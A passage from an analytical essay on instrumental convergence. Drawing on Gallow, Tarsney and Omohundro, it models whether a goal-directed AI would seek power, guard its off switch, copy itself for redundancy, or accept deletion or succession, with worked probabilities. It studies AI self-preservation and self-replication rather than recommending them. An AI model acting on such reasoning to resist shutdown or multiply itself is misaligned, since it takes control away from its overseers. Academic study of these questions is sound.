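where P_A(W) is the probability that A brings about world W. This is 1 if the result is certain and 0.5 if there are four equally likely results. The expected utility of an uncertain act is an average of several random numbers, so it tends to lie near the middle. That of a certain act is a single random number, which makes the act more likely to be the best available and also more likely to be the worst. Proposition 4 is that an act's chance of being the agent's choice rises as it leaves less to chance. In Gallow's illustration, which has three acts, the probabilities are about 38%, 33% and 29%.

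This bias may even make survival less likely. Suppose the forest agent can shut down, with one certain result, or carry on in either of two ways, each with four equally likely results. Under Gallow's assumptions, the agent has a probability of about 40% of shutting down and about 30% of choosing each of the other acts. Shutting down is the most likely single act, although the agent is still more likely to carry on than to shut down. Gallow remarks that if an agent is highly novel and disruptive, protecting its life may leave more to chance than ending it.

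Proposition 5 sets a minimum of 1/2^(n−1) on the probability that the agent chooses any given act in a grand-world decision with n acts. This is 25% for three acts and 12.5% for four. To be chosen, an act has to beat n − 1 rivals, each at even odds. Beating one rival can only make beating the next more likely, because it is evidence that the act has a high utility. So if an agent has three acts available and one is to accept its own deletion, it will choose that one at least a quarter of the time, however strong the other biases are.

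### Choices that lead to more choices

Gallow finds two further biases when the agent makes a series of decisions. Suppose there are five prizes, one offered each day, and the agent can either take today's prize, which ends the game, or wait for tomorrow's. An agent that Gallow calls sophisticated plans around what it expects to want later, so it compares the first prize with the best of the other four. If we draw the strength of its desire for each prize from the same distribution, the first is its favourite only one time in five, so it waits 80% of the time. A resolute agent, which picks a whole plan at the start and sticks to it, also tends to wait, because four of the five plans begin with waiting.

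The bias towards keeping the same desires is similar. Suppose an agent will later choose between a and b, and can first change its desires so that it is sure to choose a. If it changes them, it gets the world where it chooses a with changed desires. If it keeps them, it gets whichever it prefers of two other worlds, where it chooses a or b with its original desires. If the values of the three worlds are random draws, the better of those two beats the third two times in three. Gallow claims only that keeping desires is more likely than not in many decisions of this kind, and he regards it as the most plausible item on Bostrom's list of things that are useful for almost any goal.

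The bias towards later choices does not give survival the same support, even though a dead agent makes no choices. In Gallow's counterexample, the agent can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If it survives, it faces the same choice again. A resolute agent with random desires is much more likely to play than to take the safe option, because most of the plans begin with playing. The effect is weaker for a sophisticated agent.

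The example is contrived, since being safe rarely means having nothing left to decide. Where survival keeps the agent's choices open, the bias does favour it. Gallow concludes that there is no general bias towards survival, and that whether the bias favours survival depends on the decision the agent faces. He therefore thinks these biases give at best weak support to Bostrom's further claim that catastrophe is the default result of creating a superintelligent machine.

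### The objection about position

A commenter on Gallow's online draft *Instrumental Convergence?* objected that its one-off decisions leave out why survival, technology and resources are supposed to be useful, which is that they put an agent in a better position to pursue its goal later. The commenter proposed a model with a million time steps, in which a thousand numbers describe the world and the agent can change them slightly at each step. Early on, the agent can also spend a step on technology that makes every later change larger. For nearly every random goal, the agent would then seem to do better by getting the technology first.

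Gallow replied that the results for one-off decisions extend to longer ones, because a resolute agent chooses once, between whole plans. Given any two plans, the agent is equally likely to prefer either. Plans that begin by seeking power are more numerous, which makes the agent more likely to choose one of them, but they also leave more to chance, which makes it less likely. He did not know which effect would be larger in the commenter's model.

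The commenter answered that comparing one whole plan with another is the wrong test. If a hundred plans are equally likely to be the best, and one begins with shutting down while the other ninety-nine begin with carrying on, any two plans have even odds, but the agent has a 99% chance of carrying on. The commenter also described a version that involves no chance and in which the technology does not change the number of actions. Neither of Gallow's two biases applies there, yet larger changes are still an obvious advantage.

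I think the commenter is right about the logic, and Gallow's own result about waiting for prizes is an example of it. In a one-off decision, survival has the same consequences whatever the agent wants, so half of all agents with random desires will dislike them. In a longer decision, an agent that survives steers towards whatever it wants. Proposition 3 is still true, but it does not show that survival is useless for most goals.

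Other readers criticised the assumption that how much an agent likes one world is independent of how much it likes another, since we should expect it to value similar worlds similarly. The assumption matters a great deal for organisational form, because under it an agent that loves a full forest while the agent is running may hate the same forest once the agent is gone. Such an agent has a strong final preference for or against its own existence, whereas Bostrom's argument was about agents that need not have one.

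### When power is worth having

Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) drops the assumption of independence and includes later choices from the start. Its agents also have random utilities, but Tarsney requires only that swapping utilities between outcomes never changes the probability of drawing them, that every pattern of utilities is possible, and that the agent almost certainly cares about something. He measures an agent's power by the range of lotteries over final outcomes it can choose from.

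In the simplest case, one position offers every lottery that another does, and more. Tarsney proves that an agent with random utilities is then more likely than not to choose the first position. Extra lotteries never lower the value of the best option, and for some utilities they raise it. If the larger set of lotteries also extends beyond the smaller one in every direction, as it might with more money or energy, the agent is almost certain to choose the first position. It will also accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to get there.

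Survival fits this pattern because a dead agent has only one lottery, which is whatever happens without it. If the agent could get the same lottery by surviving and doing nothing, survival gives it at least that option and typically others. Gallow had complained that it is trivially true and uninteresting that abilities are useful when having them requires giving nothing up, since the same is true of birthday candles. Tarsney replies that his kind of power does not depend on what the agent wants, and that his results show agents giving things up or taking risks to get it.

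He admits that the argument about survival idealises a little, and the idealisation fails when a successor will take over. Suppose that the forest agent's owner will start a better agent with the same goal as soon as this one ends. The present agent can't get the forest its successor would produce by staying on and doing nothing, and perhaps it can't get it at all. Surviving no longer lets it choose the lottery that would follow its end, so survival no longer gives it more power in this sense. The weaker twin is in the same position.

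Tarsney also shows that we can't always say which of two positions gives more power. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. In one position the agent can rule out any one of them, leaving the other nine equally likely. In the other it can make any one of them three times as likely as each of the rest. Which position is better depends on how many of the outcomes would satisfy the agent.

| Agent | Expected utility if it can rule out one outcome | Expected utility if it can make one outcome three times as likely |
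|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: nine outcomes worth 1, one worth 0 | 1 | 0.92 |
| Hard to please: one outcome worth 1, nine worth 0 | 0.11 | 0.25 |

We can't predict the choice without knowing which kind of agent is more common, and no other definition of power would help. A choice between organisational forms could easily be like this. If staying single let the forest agent rule out a bare valley, while splitting made a full forest more likely, we couldn't say which it would prefer without knowing its goal.

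An agent's behaviour is easier to predict when the agent has a good chance of absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No position is better for any agent that maximises expected utility, and coming close is nearly as good. Tarsney thinks the usefulness of power may be a poor guide to what agents will do in a world of many rivals, where seeking power is risky and rules out other things worth having. He also leaves open how far real AI systems resemble agents with random goals. One reader of Gallow's draft thought the only non-arbitrary probabilities to assign to an AI's possible goals are those its actual training produces.

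### What the argument implies about form

Bostrom's four steps work just as well if "the agent" is three copies with the same goal. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, applies the drives to committees, companies and insect hives. One of the drives is to replicate, so a chess player should copy itself if it can play more chess that way. The reasoning that leads the robot to guard its off switch therefore also leads it, in many situations, to copy itself.

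Power need not depend on being a single decision-maker either. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who all like the same toppings and would each go along with anyone else's suggestion. Each has absolute power over the pizza, and none has it at the others' expense. Three copies that share a goal and defer to one another would be in a similar position. Gallow's bias towards later choices favours whichever form leaves more of them open. If the forest agent could later choose between two results as one decision-maker and among nine as three copies, and its desires for all these results were drawn from a single distribution, it would favour splitting nine times in eleven.

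These arguments give an agent with an object-level goal a reason to ensure that something capable keeps pursuing that goal. They give the agent no reason to remain one entity, except insofar as doing so helps achieve the goal.

The closest thing to a reason for preferring one form is a reason to keep the choice open. An agent that can split and merge again has every lottery available to an agent that must stay single, since it can choose never to split. Tarsney's first result implies that an agent with random utilities will more often than not want to keep that ability if it gives access to any further lotteries. An irreversible split might remove some of these lotteries, which is a reason for caution, and the same applies to three copies considering a permanent merger.

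## What redundancy shows

An agent that is free to split has an obvious reason to do so, since several copies are harder to destroy than one. Omohundro listed replication among the behaviours that a drive towards self-preservation promotes in *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* (2007), and explained why in *Rational Artificial Intelligence for the Greater Good* (2012). Damage tends to be local, so a system that spreads out is less likely to lose everything to one event. If its goal counts what its copies achieve, it will make as many as possible, for the work they do and the protection they give.

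The condition about the goal is essential. Omohundro points out that a chess robot might value only games played by its original program on its original hardware, games played by its copies as well, or good chess played by any system. If it values only the original's games, copies give it no protection, because losing the original is a total loss however many copies remain. The forest agent wants the valley forested no matter who does it, so a copy can protect its goal.

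### One, two and three copies

Suppose that each copy has a 10% chance of failing on its own at some point in the project, for instance in a fire. There is also a 2% chance of a shared-cause failure, a single event or flaw that disables all the copies at once. Any copy that survives can finish the whole valley. With n copies, the agent fails completely if the shared cause strikes or if, in the other 98% of cases, all n copies fail separately:

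P(total failure) = 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.1ⁿ

This is a simple case of what engineers call a lethal-shock model. *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (Lagos and Ávila, 2026) discusses it as one of several models of simultaneous failure. The table gives the results, with a full forest worth 100 points and a bare valley worth 0.

| Copies | Chance of total failure | Points gained by adding the latest copy | Points gained by protecting one copy from independent failure |
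|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.8% | 88.2 | 9.8 |
| 2 | 2.98% | 8.82 | 0.98 |
| 3 | 2.10% | 0.88 | 0.098 |
| 4 | 2.01% | 0.088 | 0.0098 |

The last column shows what the agent gains by making one copy immune to everything except the shared cause. If that copy is the only one, the chance of total failure falls from 11.8% to 2%, a gain of 0.098 of the goal. If it is one of three, the gain is 0.00098, a hundredth as much. A fireproof vault that means losing 5 points of forest is therefore worth building for a sole copy, but far from worth it when there are two others.

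Losing a copy for certain is worse than leaving it at risk, but the loss is still small if other copies remain. An agent that goes from three copies to two loses 0.88 points, whereas an agent that loses its only copy loses 88.2. In the earlier formula, (1 − q)V, the two remaining copies count as a replacement with a q of about 0.991. An agent with no structural preference should therefore give up at most 0.88 points to save one of its three bodies, and less if it can make a new copy for fewer points. Redundancy does not reduce any final value the agent places on a particular body.

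The calculation assumes that each copy can do the whole job. In the first forest example, each of three copies looked after a third of the valley. If no copy can take over another's third, the expected share of the valley under forest is 88.2%, the same as with one copy. The chance of losing everything falls to 2.1%, but the chance of losing at least a third of the valley rises from 11.8% to 28.6%. An agent that values half a forest more than half as much as a full one, as the earlier agent did, would still gain something by spreading the risk. But most of the benefit in the table comes from the copies' ability to take over from one another.

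### What copies cost

Protection alone does not justify making as many copies as possible. Suppose every copy after the first uses computers and electricity that could have paid for half a point of forest. The agent should then have three copies, because a fourth would add only 0.088 points. If each extra copy took away 1 point, it should have two. If each took away 10 points, it should stay single, even though it places no value on being single.

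Omohundro allows for this when he notes that redundancy uses resources and that a system must balance it against efficiency. The case for a very large population therefore depends mainly on the work the copies do. Extra copies may plant trees faster or try out more methods, and those benefits need not shrink tenfold with each copy.

### Failures that reach every copy

Adding more copies can't reduce the chance of total failure below 2%. *Modelling common cause failures of large digital I&C systems* (2014), a study of nuclear control systems, describes shared-cause failures as bypassing redundancy, one of the main principles of reliable design.

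When the Ariane 5 rocket first flew, in June 1996, it had two guidance units with identical hardware and software, one active and one on standby. This duplication was meant to improve reliability, according to the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board (1996). Extracts from the board's report at Universität Bielefeld state that about 37 seconds into the flight sequence, a value related to the rocket's horizontal velocity exceeded a limit in the standby unit's software, and the unit stopped working. The active unit failed for the same reason about 0.05 seconds later. The rocket then veered off its path, broke up and exploded, according to the European Space Agency's statement *Ariane 501* (1996). A third identical unit would almost certainly have failed as well.

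*Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures* (2022) explains that a shared-cause failure needs both a cause and a coupling factor, something that exposes several components to that cause. For three copies in one building, the coupling factor might be their location, and the agent can remove it by moving them apart, which is Omohundro's point about local damage. But moving them apart doesn't fix a flaw in the program they share. Ariane's guidance units would have failed together at any distance if they had received the same data.

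*Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) estimates how common shared failures are in US nuclear plants. For one class of pump failure, about 1.07% of failures disable two pumps at once. The figure is 1.52% for failures caused by design or construction and 3.47% for those caused by environmental conditions such as smoke or extreme temperatures. In the forest example, about 9% of the failures between two copies would be shared, which is much more pessimistic. That may be reasonable for software, because copies of a program have all their bugs in common and don't wear out one at a time as pumps do.

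Making the copies different can therefore be worth more than adding another one. Suppose that different hardware and separately written software halved the shared risk, to 1%. With three copies, the chance of total failure would fall from 2.10% to 1.10%. That would save a full point of forest, more than ten times as much as a fourth identical copy would. Even if the less familiar designs raised each copy's own chance of failure from 10% to 15%, the chance of total failure would still fall, to 1.33%. But according to *Modelling common cause failures*, diversity never removes shared failures completely, and copies that differ too much may no longer have the same goal.

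The size of the shared risk is also hard to estimate. Ma and colleagues count 25 complete common-cause failures, in which a whole group of components failed, from 1997 to 2001, but only 2 from 2017 to 2020. They expect the shortage of events to make future estimates harder. The forest agent would have a worse problem, because it can learn from the loss of one copy but not from an event that destroys them all. If it has gone a long time without total failure, the shared risk may be low, or the agent may just have been lucky.

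### Redundancy inside one machine

A single agent can also contain redundant parts. In *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (lectures from 1952, published in 1956), von Neumann asked how to build a dependable machine from parts that sometimes give the wrong output. Without protection, errors accumulate. If a simple memory unit has a 1% chance of error in each cycle, it has only about a 57% chance of holding the right value after 100 cycles.

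His first remedy was to feed the same information into three identical machines and accept the majority's answer. If each machine is wrong 10% of the time, and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong only 2.8% of the time. But the part that takes the vote can also fail. Shannon (1958), in *Von Neumann's Contributions to Automata Theory*, compares this to the question of who will watch the watchman. If each machine has an error rate of η and the vote-taker has an error rate of ε, the final error rate is

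ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³)

For an η of 10% and an ε of 1%, this is about 3.7%. More rounds of voting lower it to just over 1%, but no further, because the last vote-taker can still malfunction. If ε is 1/6 or more, voting can't keep errors under control, and repeated rounds bring the answer closer to chance. Von Neumann's construction also roughly triples the number of parts for every further step in a calculation, so 160 steps would need about 2 × 10⁷⁶ parts, which he put somewhat above the number of electrons in the universe.

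His second remedy, multiplexing, replaces each wire with a bundle of wires. A bundle counts as "yes" if at least 93% of its wires carry a signal, and as "no" if at most 7% do. After each operation, further parts compare wires from across the bundle and push the share carrying a signal back towards 0% or 100%, whichever is nearer. If the basic parts fail 0.5% of the time, a bundle of 1,000 wires malfunctions in about 3% of operations. With 20,000 wires, the chance is less than one in 10¹⁸. Shannon describes a version with 60,000-fold redundancy in which a machine as complex and fast as the brain would make about one error in a hundred years.

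Multiplexing has limits too, since it can't make errors as rare as we like if the basic parts err more than 1.07% of the time. The neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch recalled in *Reliable Systems Using Unreliable Units* that von Neumann was unhappy with his own findings because they required better neurons than he could expect in real brains. Gács (1986) adds that stored information decays and needs active maintenance, so redundancy takes ongoing resources as well as initial ones.

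Shared causes are a problem inside a machine as well. Von Neumann assumed that parts fail independently, though he admitted that it would be much more realistic to treat their failures as dependent. He also saw that errors can reinforce each other when signals return to the parts they came from. To prevent this, multiplexing shuffles the wires in each bundle so that one part's mistake does not keep reaching the same group of parts.

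### Many bodies and many decision-makers

Von Neumann's three separate machines form a single decision-maker, because none of them acts until the vote is decided. The earlier objection to *ai will multiply*, that a single program spread over millions of computers is already redundant, relies on a similar point.

The formula for total failure supports this objection, because it depends on the number of bodies, the risk to each and the shared risk, but not on the number of decision-makers. If one program runs on three computers and any one of them can keep it going, its chance of total failure is 2.10%, the same as for three separate copies.

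However, the number of decision-makers can affect the risks. Suppose the program stops unless its three computers can communicate, and there is a 5% chance that the link between them will fail permanently. Its chance of total failure then rises to about 7%. Three copies that can each decide alone do not face this added risk.

But an agent can avoid it if each part can decide alone but doesn't always do so. *The Stability of Biological Systems*, also by McCulloch, describes such an arrangement in the reticular formation, a network of cells in the brainstem. Command passes from point to point from moment to moment, which he calls "redundancy of potential command". A forest agent with this design would be one decision-maker while the link worked and three if it broke. A commenter on another forum post, *agis as collectives*, doubts there is a sharp line between a single AI and several, and this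 agent would be hard to classify as either.

Bad decisions are a different risk. A single program that adopts a disastrous planting plan will carry it out on every computer. Separate decision-makers may avoid this if they reason differently or have different information, but identical copies with the same information will tend to choose the same plan.

Even when the copies' mistakes are independent, acting separately may be more dangerous. Suppose that each of three copies has a 10% chance of deciding to do something that would ruin the whole valley, such as releasing an invasive species. If each can act alone, the chance that at least one will do it is 27.1%. If they need a majority vote to act, and the voting system is reliable, the chance is 2.8%. The safest number of decision-makers therefore depends on how the copies are likely to fail. Acting separately helps when a failed copy simply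 stops, because the others can carry on without it, but acting as one is safer when a failed copy can do serious harm.

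## What mortality shows

Copies reduce the chance of losing everything at once, but the remaining risk adds up over the years, so they can only delay an AI's end. The computer scientist Fisher argues in *Is your robot afraid of dying (and why you should care)?* that an AI with a sense of time and a little knowledge of physics could work out that it will one day stop existing, if only because the universe will run down. He suggests that an AI that understood this might aim to preserve itself until the best time to end, rather than for as long as possible.

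Let λ be the yearly risk that the agent ends, along with all its backups, and suppose for now that this risk is constant. The chance that the agent is still running after t years is then e^(−λt). At a risk of 1% a year, this is about 90% after ten years and 37% after a hundred.

### What the remaining years are worth

Suppose that each year in which the agent remains one and the same decision-maker is worth b points to it, whatever happens to the valley. The expected total is b multiplied by the chance of reaching each future moment, added up over all of them:

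∫ b e^(−λt) dt = b/λ

At a risk of 1% a year, the agent can expect to last 100 years, so remaining itself is worth 100b. Similarly, Barro and Friedman (1977) show in *On Uncertain Lifetimes* that if a consumer enjoys every year equally and doesn't discount the future, their expected lifetime utility is their expected length of life multiplied by the utility of one year.

If b is 0.1, the total is 10 points, the same as the bonus k for staying single in the earlier agent that agreed to split for a gain of 15. Mortality therefore gives this agent's preference a finite total weight, but only because b was already finite. An agent with a lexical preference ranks even one more year as itself above any amount of forest, and expecting only a hundred such years doesn't change that ranking.

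The result also depends on how the risk changes with age. Human mortality rises with age, and *Yaari with Stochastic Mortality* (Milevsky, 2011) gives a popular formula for it, the Gompertz law, in which the risk grows exponentially. A rising risk makes the total smaller, while a falling risk can make it infinite, even for an agent that is certain to end. Suppose the agent gets better at protecting itself, so that its annual risk after t years is 1/(100 + t). The risk starts at 1%, and the agent has a 50% chance of lasting 100 years and a 10% chance of lasting 900. Its chance of surviving falls towards zero, but so slowly that its expected lifespan is infinite. Fisher's point about the universe restores the bound on the preference, because a last possible date makes the expected lifespan finite.

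### As the risk approaches zero

With a constant risk, b/λ is finite for every λ above zero, but it grows without limit as λ approaches zero. An agent with b = 0.1 values staying itself at 10 points when its risk is 1% a year and at 100 points, as much as a full forest, when its risk is 0.1%, even though its yearly preference is the same. Lowering an agent's risk can therefore make it much less willing to split.

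Discounting restores a bound on the total. Milevsky writes in *My Lunch with Professor Menahem Yaari* that most economic models before the 1960s had people die at a fixed and known time. Yaari (1965) dropped that assumption in *Uncertain Lifetime, Life Insurance, and the Theory of the Consumer*. Bommier (2007) explains in *Mortality, Time Preference and Life-Cycle Models* that Yaari multiplies the utility of each future moment by the chance of being alive then and by a separate discount for delay. If that discount has a constant rate ρ, it adds to the death rate λ, and the total becomes b/(λ + ρ), which can never exceed b/ρ.

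| Yearly risk of ending | Value of remaining itself, no discounting | Value with a 2% yearly discount |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100b | 33b |
| 0.1% | 1,000b | 48b |
| 0.01% | 10,000b | 49.8b |
| 0 | Infinite | 50b |

A rational agent may have no reason to care less about a year merely because it comes later. In Bommier's alternative, agents have no such time preference but dislike gambling over how long they live. Suppose a life of T years is worth 50b(1 − e^(−T/50)), so that each extra year adds slightly less than the one before and no life is worth more than 50b. Under a constant risk of death λ, the expected value is b/(λ + 0.02), the same as with a 2% discount. The expected value is bounded because the value of a life has a ceiling of 50b. Risk aversion alone would not bound it. If the value of a life grew with the square root of its length, the expected value would still rise without limit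 as λ fell towards zero.

### A goal that takes a thousand years

Suppose the agent places no value on its own form and wants an ancient forest, which someone must look after for 1,000 years. At a mortality risk of 1% a year, the agent's chance of lasting that long is e^(−10), about 0.00005, or one in 22,000.

The agent does much better if it arranges for successors. Let f be the probability that, when one agent ends, another faithfully takes over the goal. The line of successors breaks only when an agent ends and the handover fails, so its yearly risk of breaking is λ(1 − f), and it lasts 1,000 years with probability e^(−1000λ(1 − f)).

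| Chance of a faithful successor | Chance that the line lasts 1,000 years | Yearly risk at which one agent would do as well alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00005 | 1% |
| 0.5 | 0.007 | 0.5% |
| 0.9 | 0.37 | 0.1% |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.01% |

To match a line with 99% reliable handovers, a lone agent would have to make itself a hundred times safer. At 50%, though, succession is nearly as hopeless as going it alone. A thousand years brings ten endings on average, and few lines survive ten coin tosses. (The figure is 0.007, and not 0.5¹⁰ or 0.001, because some lines are lucky and have fewer endings.)

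An agent with the indexical goal "that I look after the forest for 1,000 years" has only one chance in 22,000 of achieving it, unless it counts its successors as itself.

The earlier formula, k + (1 − q)V, combines the two calculations, with k = b/λ and q = f. If V = 90, f = 0.99 and b = 0.1, the agent should give up at most 10 + 0.9, or 10.9 points, to avoid ending today. Ten of those points come from the value it places on itself, so without b it should give up at most 0.9.

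### Repairing the body or replacing it

An agent with limited resources has to choose between making itself last and preparing successors. Animals face a similar trade-off, and in 1977 the biologist Thomas Kirkwood based his disposable soma theory of ageing on it. The soma is the body apart from the germ line, the cells that carry genes to the next generation. *A unified framework for evolutionary genetic and physiological theories of aging* (Lemaître, Moorad and colleagues, 2024) explains that copying errors in the germ line damage every later generation, so selection should keep them rare. Kirkwood argued that genes do better to forgo equally accurate copying and repair in the soma, because it would use energy that the animal needs for growth and reproduction.

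According to *Reproductive Benefit of Oxidative Damage*, 90% of wild mice are dead by ten months, though they might live three years under protection. Repairs that keep a mouse fit much beyond ten months therefore help at most one mouse in ten, while food used for keeping warm or breeding helps immediately. Kowald and Kirkwood (2016), in *Can aging be programmed?*, report that in mathematical models of the theory, the level of maintenance that maximises fitness is always below the level that would prevent ageing. More maintenance would lengthen life but lower fertility by enough to reduce overall fitness.

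The forest agent can do the same kind of calculation. Suppose its yearly risk is 1%, its handovers succeed 90% of the time, and it can afford one improvement. Halving its own risk would raise the chance of an ancient forest from 37% to 61%, while making handovers 99% reliable would raise it to 90%, so the agent should spend the money on its successors. But if handovers were already 99% reliable and the same money would only bring them to 99.2%, the chance would rise from 90% to 92%. Halving its own risk would raise the chance to 95%, so the agent should spend the money on itself. Unlike the organisms in Kirkwood's models, the agent may do best to invest heavily in its own upkeep, if that is cheap.

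The evidence that animals make this trade is mixed. *dispose the disposable soma theory* describes an experiment by Mitchell, Simpson and colleagues (2024) on more than 120 mice. Some females died from problems in giving birth, but those that stopped breeding had no higher risk of death afterwards, contrary to what the theory predicts. In the experiment reported in *Symbionts unmask the latent trade-off between reproduction and survival*, larger broods were associated with a higher risk of death for mothers that carried mites and a lower risk for mothers that didn't. Reproduction may therefore reduce survival only in hard conditions. Lemaître and colleagues also describe a rival explanation that doesn't require scarce resources, in which ageing comes from processes that help the young animal grow and then continue too strongly or too weakly in later life. The forest agent's calculation holds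 under either explanation, because it depends on what the agent itself gives up and risks, not on why mice grow old.

### When to give way to a relative

Disposable soma concerns how much to spend on oneself. Hamilton's rule concerns when to give something up for another. The biologist Hamilton (1963), in *The Evolution of Altruistic Behavior*, imagined a gene that makes an animal help others at its own expense. The gene spreads if the behaviour benefits the gene, whether or not it benefits the animal. In its usual form the rule is

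rb > c

where c is the cost to the helper, b is now the benefit to the recipient, and r is their relatedness, roughly the chance that the recipient carries the same gene by descent. For full siblings r is one half, so the benefit must be more than twice the cost. An animal acting on this principle would give its life for more than two brothers, Hamilton wrote, but not for fewer. Hamilton (1964) added that there is nothing special about offspring apart from their closeness and their place in the next generation, since a full sibling is just as close.

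In *Helping in cooperatively breeding long-tailed tits*, Hatchwell, Gullett and Adams (2014) estimate the quantities in the rule for a small British bird. When a pair's nest fails late in the season, one of them may help to feed another pair's chicks, usually those of a relative. The study estimates that helping lowers a bird's chance of surviving to the next season from 0.79 to 0.56. Multiplying that drop of 0.23 by the yearly chance of raising a son that goes on to breed (0.26) and by a father's relatedness to his brood (0.48) gives a loss of 0.0287. The helper adds about 0.292 such sons to the brood it feeds. Multiplying this by its average relatedness to them (0.16) gives a gain of 0.0467, and better survival of the chicks' father raises the gain to 0.0479, which is 67% more than the loss.

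The estimated cost of helping is less certain than its decimal places imply. Helpers survived as often as birds that had no relative to help. Hatchwell and colleagues infer a loss by assuming that the helpers were in better condition to begin with. *Can Hamilton's rule be violated?* also questions whether field studies of this kind test the rule, because the result can depend on how researchers define costs and benefits.

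For the forest agent, f can stand in for relatedness, since it is the chance that the other party has the goal. The earlier choice between two agents with one computer has the form of Hamilton's rule. The weaker agent gives up a forest worth 70 for one worth 80, so it should step aside when 80f is greater than 70. Hamilton's remark about siblings also applies, because the agent has no reason to prefer a successor it made itself to an equally reliable stranger with the same goal.

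### Selection does not choose

The comparison with animals does not show what anyone ought to do. *The inclusive fitness controversy* defines Hamilton's rule as a condition for a trait to become more common in a population under natural selection. Long-tailed tits don't apply the rule when they help; birds inclined to help left more copies of the relevant genes. The rule also applies to machines shaped by selection. In *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism*, it correctly predicted the outcome in evolving robots. But an agent that chooses weighs options by its own goal. If that goal includes a value for remaining itself, the success of self-sacrificing birds does not show that the agent is mistaken.

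Unlike natural selection, an agent can also plan ahead. Kowald and Kirkwood call evolution "myopic" because selection doesn't favour a trait now for benefits it would bring in the distant future. The forest agent can train a successor today for a drought it expects in 300 years.

Biology also doesn't show that agents should end on schedule to make room for better ones. Kowald and Kirkwood examined the old idea that ageing evolved for that purpose. They simulated animals with an inherited maximum lifespan, starting at 20, 50 or 100 years, and in every case the maximum rose over the generations. Most mutations are harmful, so the young are not automatically better, and an animal that reaches old age probably has better genes than average. The forest agent can test a successor before handing over and keep running if the successor is worse. With a constant λ, retiring early also makes it no safer,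 because its replacement is just as likely to end next year. Fisher's "optimal time" exists only if something changes, such as the agent wearing out or a better successor becoming available.

### Short goals and doomed desires

Many goals take too little time for a successor to matter much. An agent that needs one year has a 99% chance of lasting that long, so a perfect successor adds only one percentage point and may not be worth arranging. Gallow's milk-delivering agent has no use for a successor once the milk arrives. The forest agent's original sixty-year project is an intermediate case. The agent alone has a 55% chance of lasting to the end, but with 99% reliable handovers, the chance that it or a successor will do so is more than 99%.

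Discounting also reduces the value of distant goals. At the 2% rate that limited the value of remaining itself to 50b, a forest that is ready in 1,000 years is worth about two billionths of the same forest today. An agent that discounts everything at that rate has a bounded wish to persist, but almost no reason to arrange a thousand-year succession. Explaining how an agent could have both the bounded wish and a reason to arrange the succession requires another source for the bound, such as a steady risk of ending, or a reason to discount the agent's own existence but not the forest.

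A different objection is that an agent may want to persist for its own sake, and knowing that it will eventually fail doesn't refute that desire. Fisher writes that, as all things will die, "extreme actions will not make a difference ultimately," but they can still change how long the agent lasts. An agent with b = 0.1 and a yearly risk of 1% expects 10 points from remaining itself, and an extreme action that halved the risk would double this to 20. The agent would still end, but a hundred years later on average. It has reason to give up as many as 10 points for that, but no more.

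Besides relying on resignation, Fisher suggests building an AI as one individual with many instances that share their experiences, much like an ant colony, so that losing one instance doesn't threaten the individual. He also proposes a rule that adds up an action's weighted harms to human health, to society and to the AI's own mind. Because the weights are finite, such an AI would give up its mind to prevent a large enough harm to human health or society. But it would be just as willing to do so if it could live forever, because that willingness comes from the rule.

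His argument from mortality does hold for an agent that wants only to exist forever and sees no value in a longer life that still ends, though this is an unusual desire. A constant risk of destruction above zero gives every plan the same zero chance of success, so the agent is indifferent between all of them, including splitting and shutting down. But if the agent thinks there is even a one-in-a-billion chance that the physics is wrong, it will prefer whichever plan is most likely to let it exist forever in that case, however much the plan harms the forest.

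## What the distribution of resources and information shows

Even an agent that could last forever would have to act in particular places. The forest agent's water, soil and seedlings are spread across the valley, and using them well depends on local conditions, such as which slope has just had rain. If one decision-maker directs everything, information about those conditions has to reach it and its instructions have to travel back. Spreading out protects an agent from local damage, but it can also change how well the agent acts when nothing is damaged.

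### One centre with perfect communication

Economists study this problem in the theory of teams. In *Economic Theory of Teams* (1972), Marschak and Radner study how best to provide information and divide it among decision-makers who share the same interests and beliefs. If we count agents by their goals, such a team is one agent with several decision-makers.

If messages use no resources and arrive instantly, and computing power is unlimited, one centre does at least as well as any team with the same goal. The centre can collect everything the members know, work out what each would have done, and order that, or order something better if the combined information allows it. Member i of the team chooses its action by a rule aᵢ(yᵢ), where yᵢ is its own information. The centre can choose that action by any rule aᵢ(y₁, …, yₙ), which includes all the rules open to the team.

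Van Zandt's *Structure and Returns to Scale of Real-Time Hierarchical Resource Allocation* (2002) starts from a similar benchmark, in which a single manager can run a firm of any size. He adds that this works even if the firm's parts have conflicting aims and private information, because the manager can collect reports and decide by a rule fixed in advance. Melumad, Mookherjee and Reichelstein write in *Contract Complexity, Incentives, and the Value of Delegation* that where this reasoning applies, delegation at best equals central control and is often worse.

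The benchmark still gives an agent no reason to prefer unity. If messages take no time or resources, each of three copies can also receive all the information, work out the centre's plan and carry out its own part. Both forms then produce the same forest, so an agent with no structural preference is indifferent between them. Any advantage for one form must come from limits on communication or computing.

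### What delay costs

Suppose that a sluice gate at the far end of the valley should be open in one local condition and shut in another, and that the condition flips at an average rate of 0.05 a minute, or once every 20 minutes. A centre that acts on information d minutes old sets the gate correctly with probability

(1 + e^(−0.1d)) / 2

This is the probability that the condition has flipped an even number of times, including zero, since the centre's information left the gate. It starts at 100% and falls towards 50%, where the information is no more accurate than a coin toss.

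The agent could instead put a second decision-maker at the gate. It would react at once, but it would sometimes misjudge the condition because it would have no readings from the rest of the valley. Suppose it is right 90% of the time. The two arrangements are then equally good when e^(−0.1d) is 0.8, at a delay of about 2.2 minutes, and splitting is better at longer delays.

| Age of the centre's information | Centre is right | Gain from splitting, in percentage points |
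|---|---|---|
| 0 minutes | 100% | −10 |
| 1 minute | 95% | −5 |
| 2.2 minutes | 90% | 0 |
| 5 minutes | 80% | 10 |
| 20 minutes | 57% | 33 |
| Very old | 50% | 40 |

If each percentage point is worth one point of forest, the last column gives what the agent loses by remaining one decision-maker. The earlier agent with a bonus k of 10 for staying single would split only if the delay exceeded 5.1 minutes.

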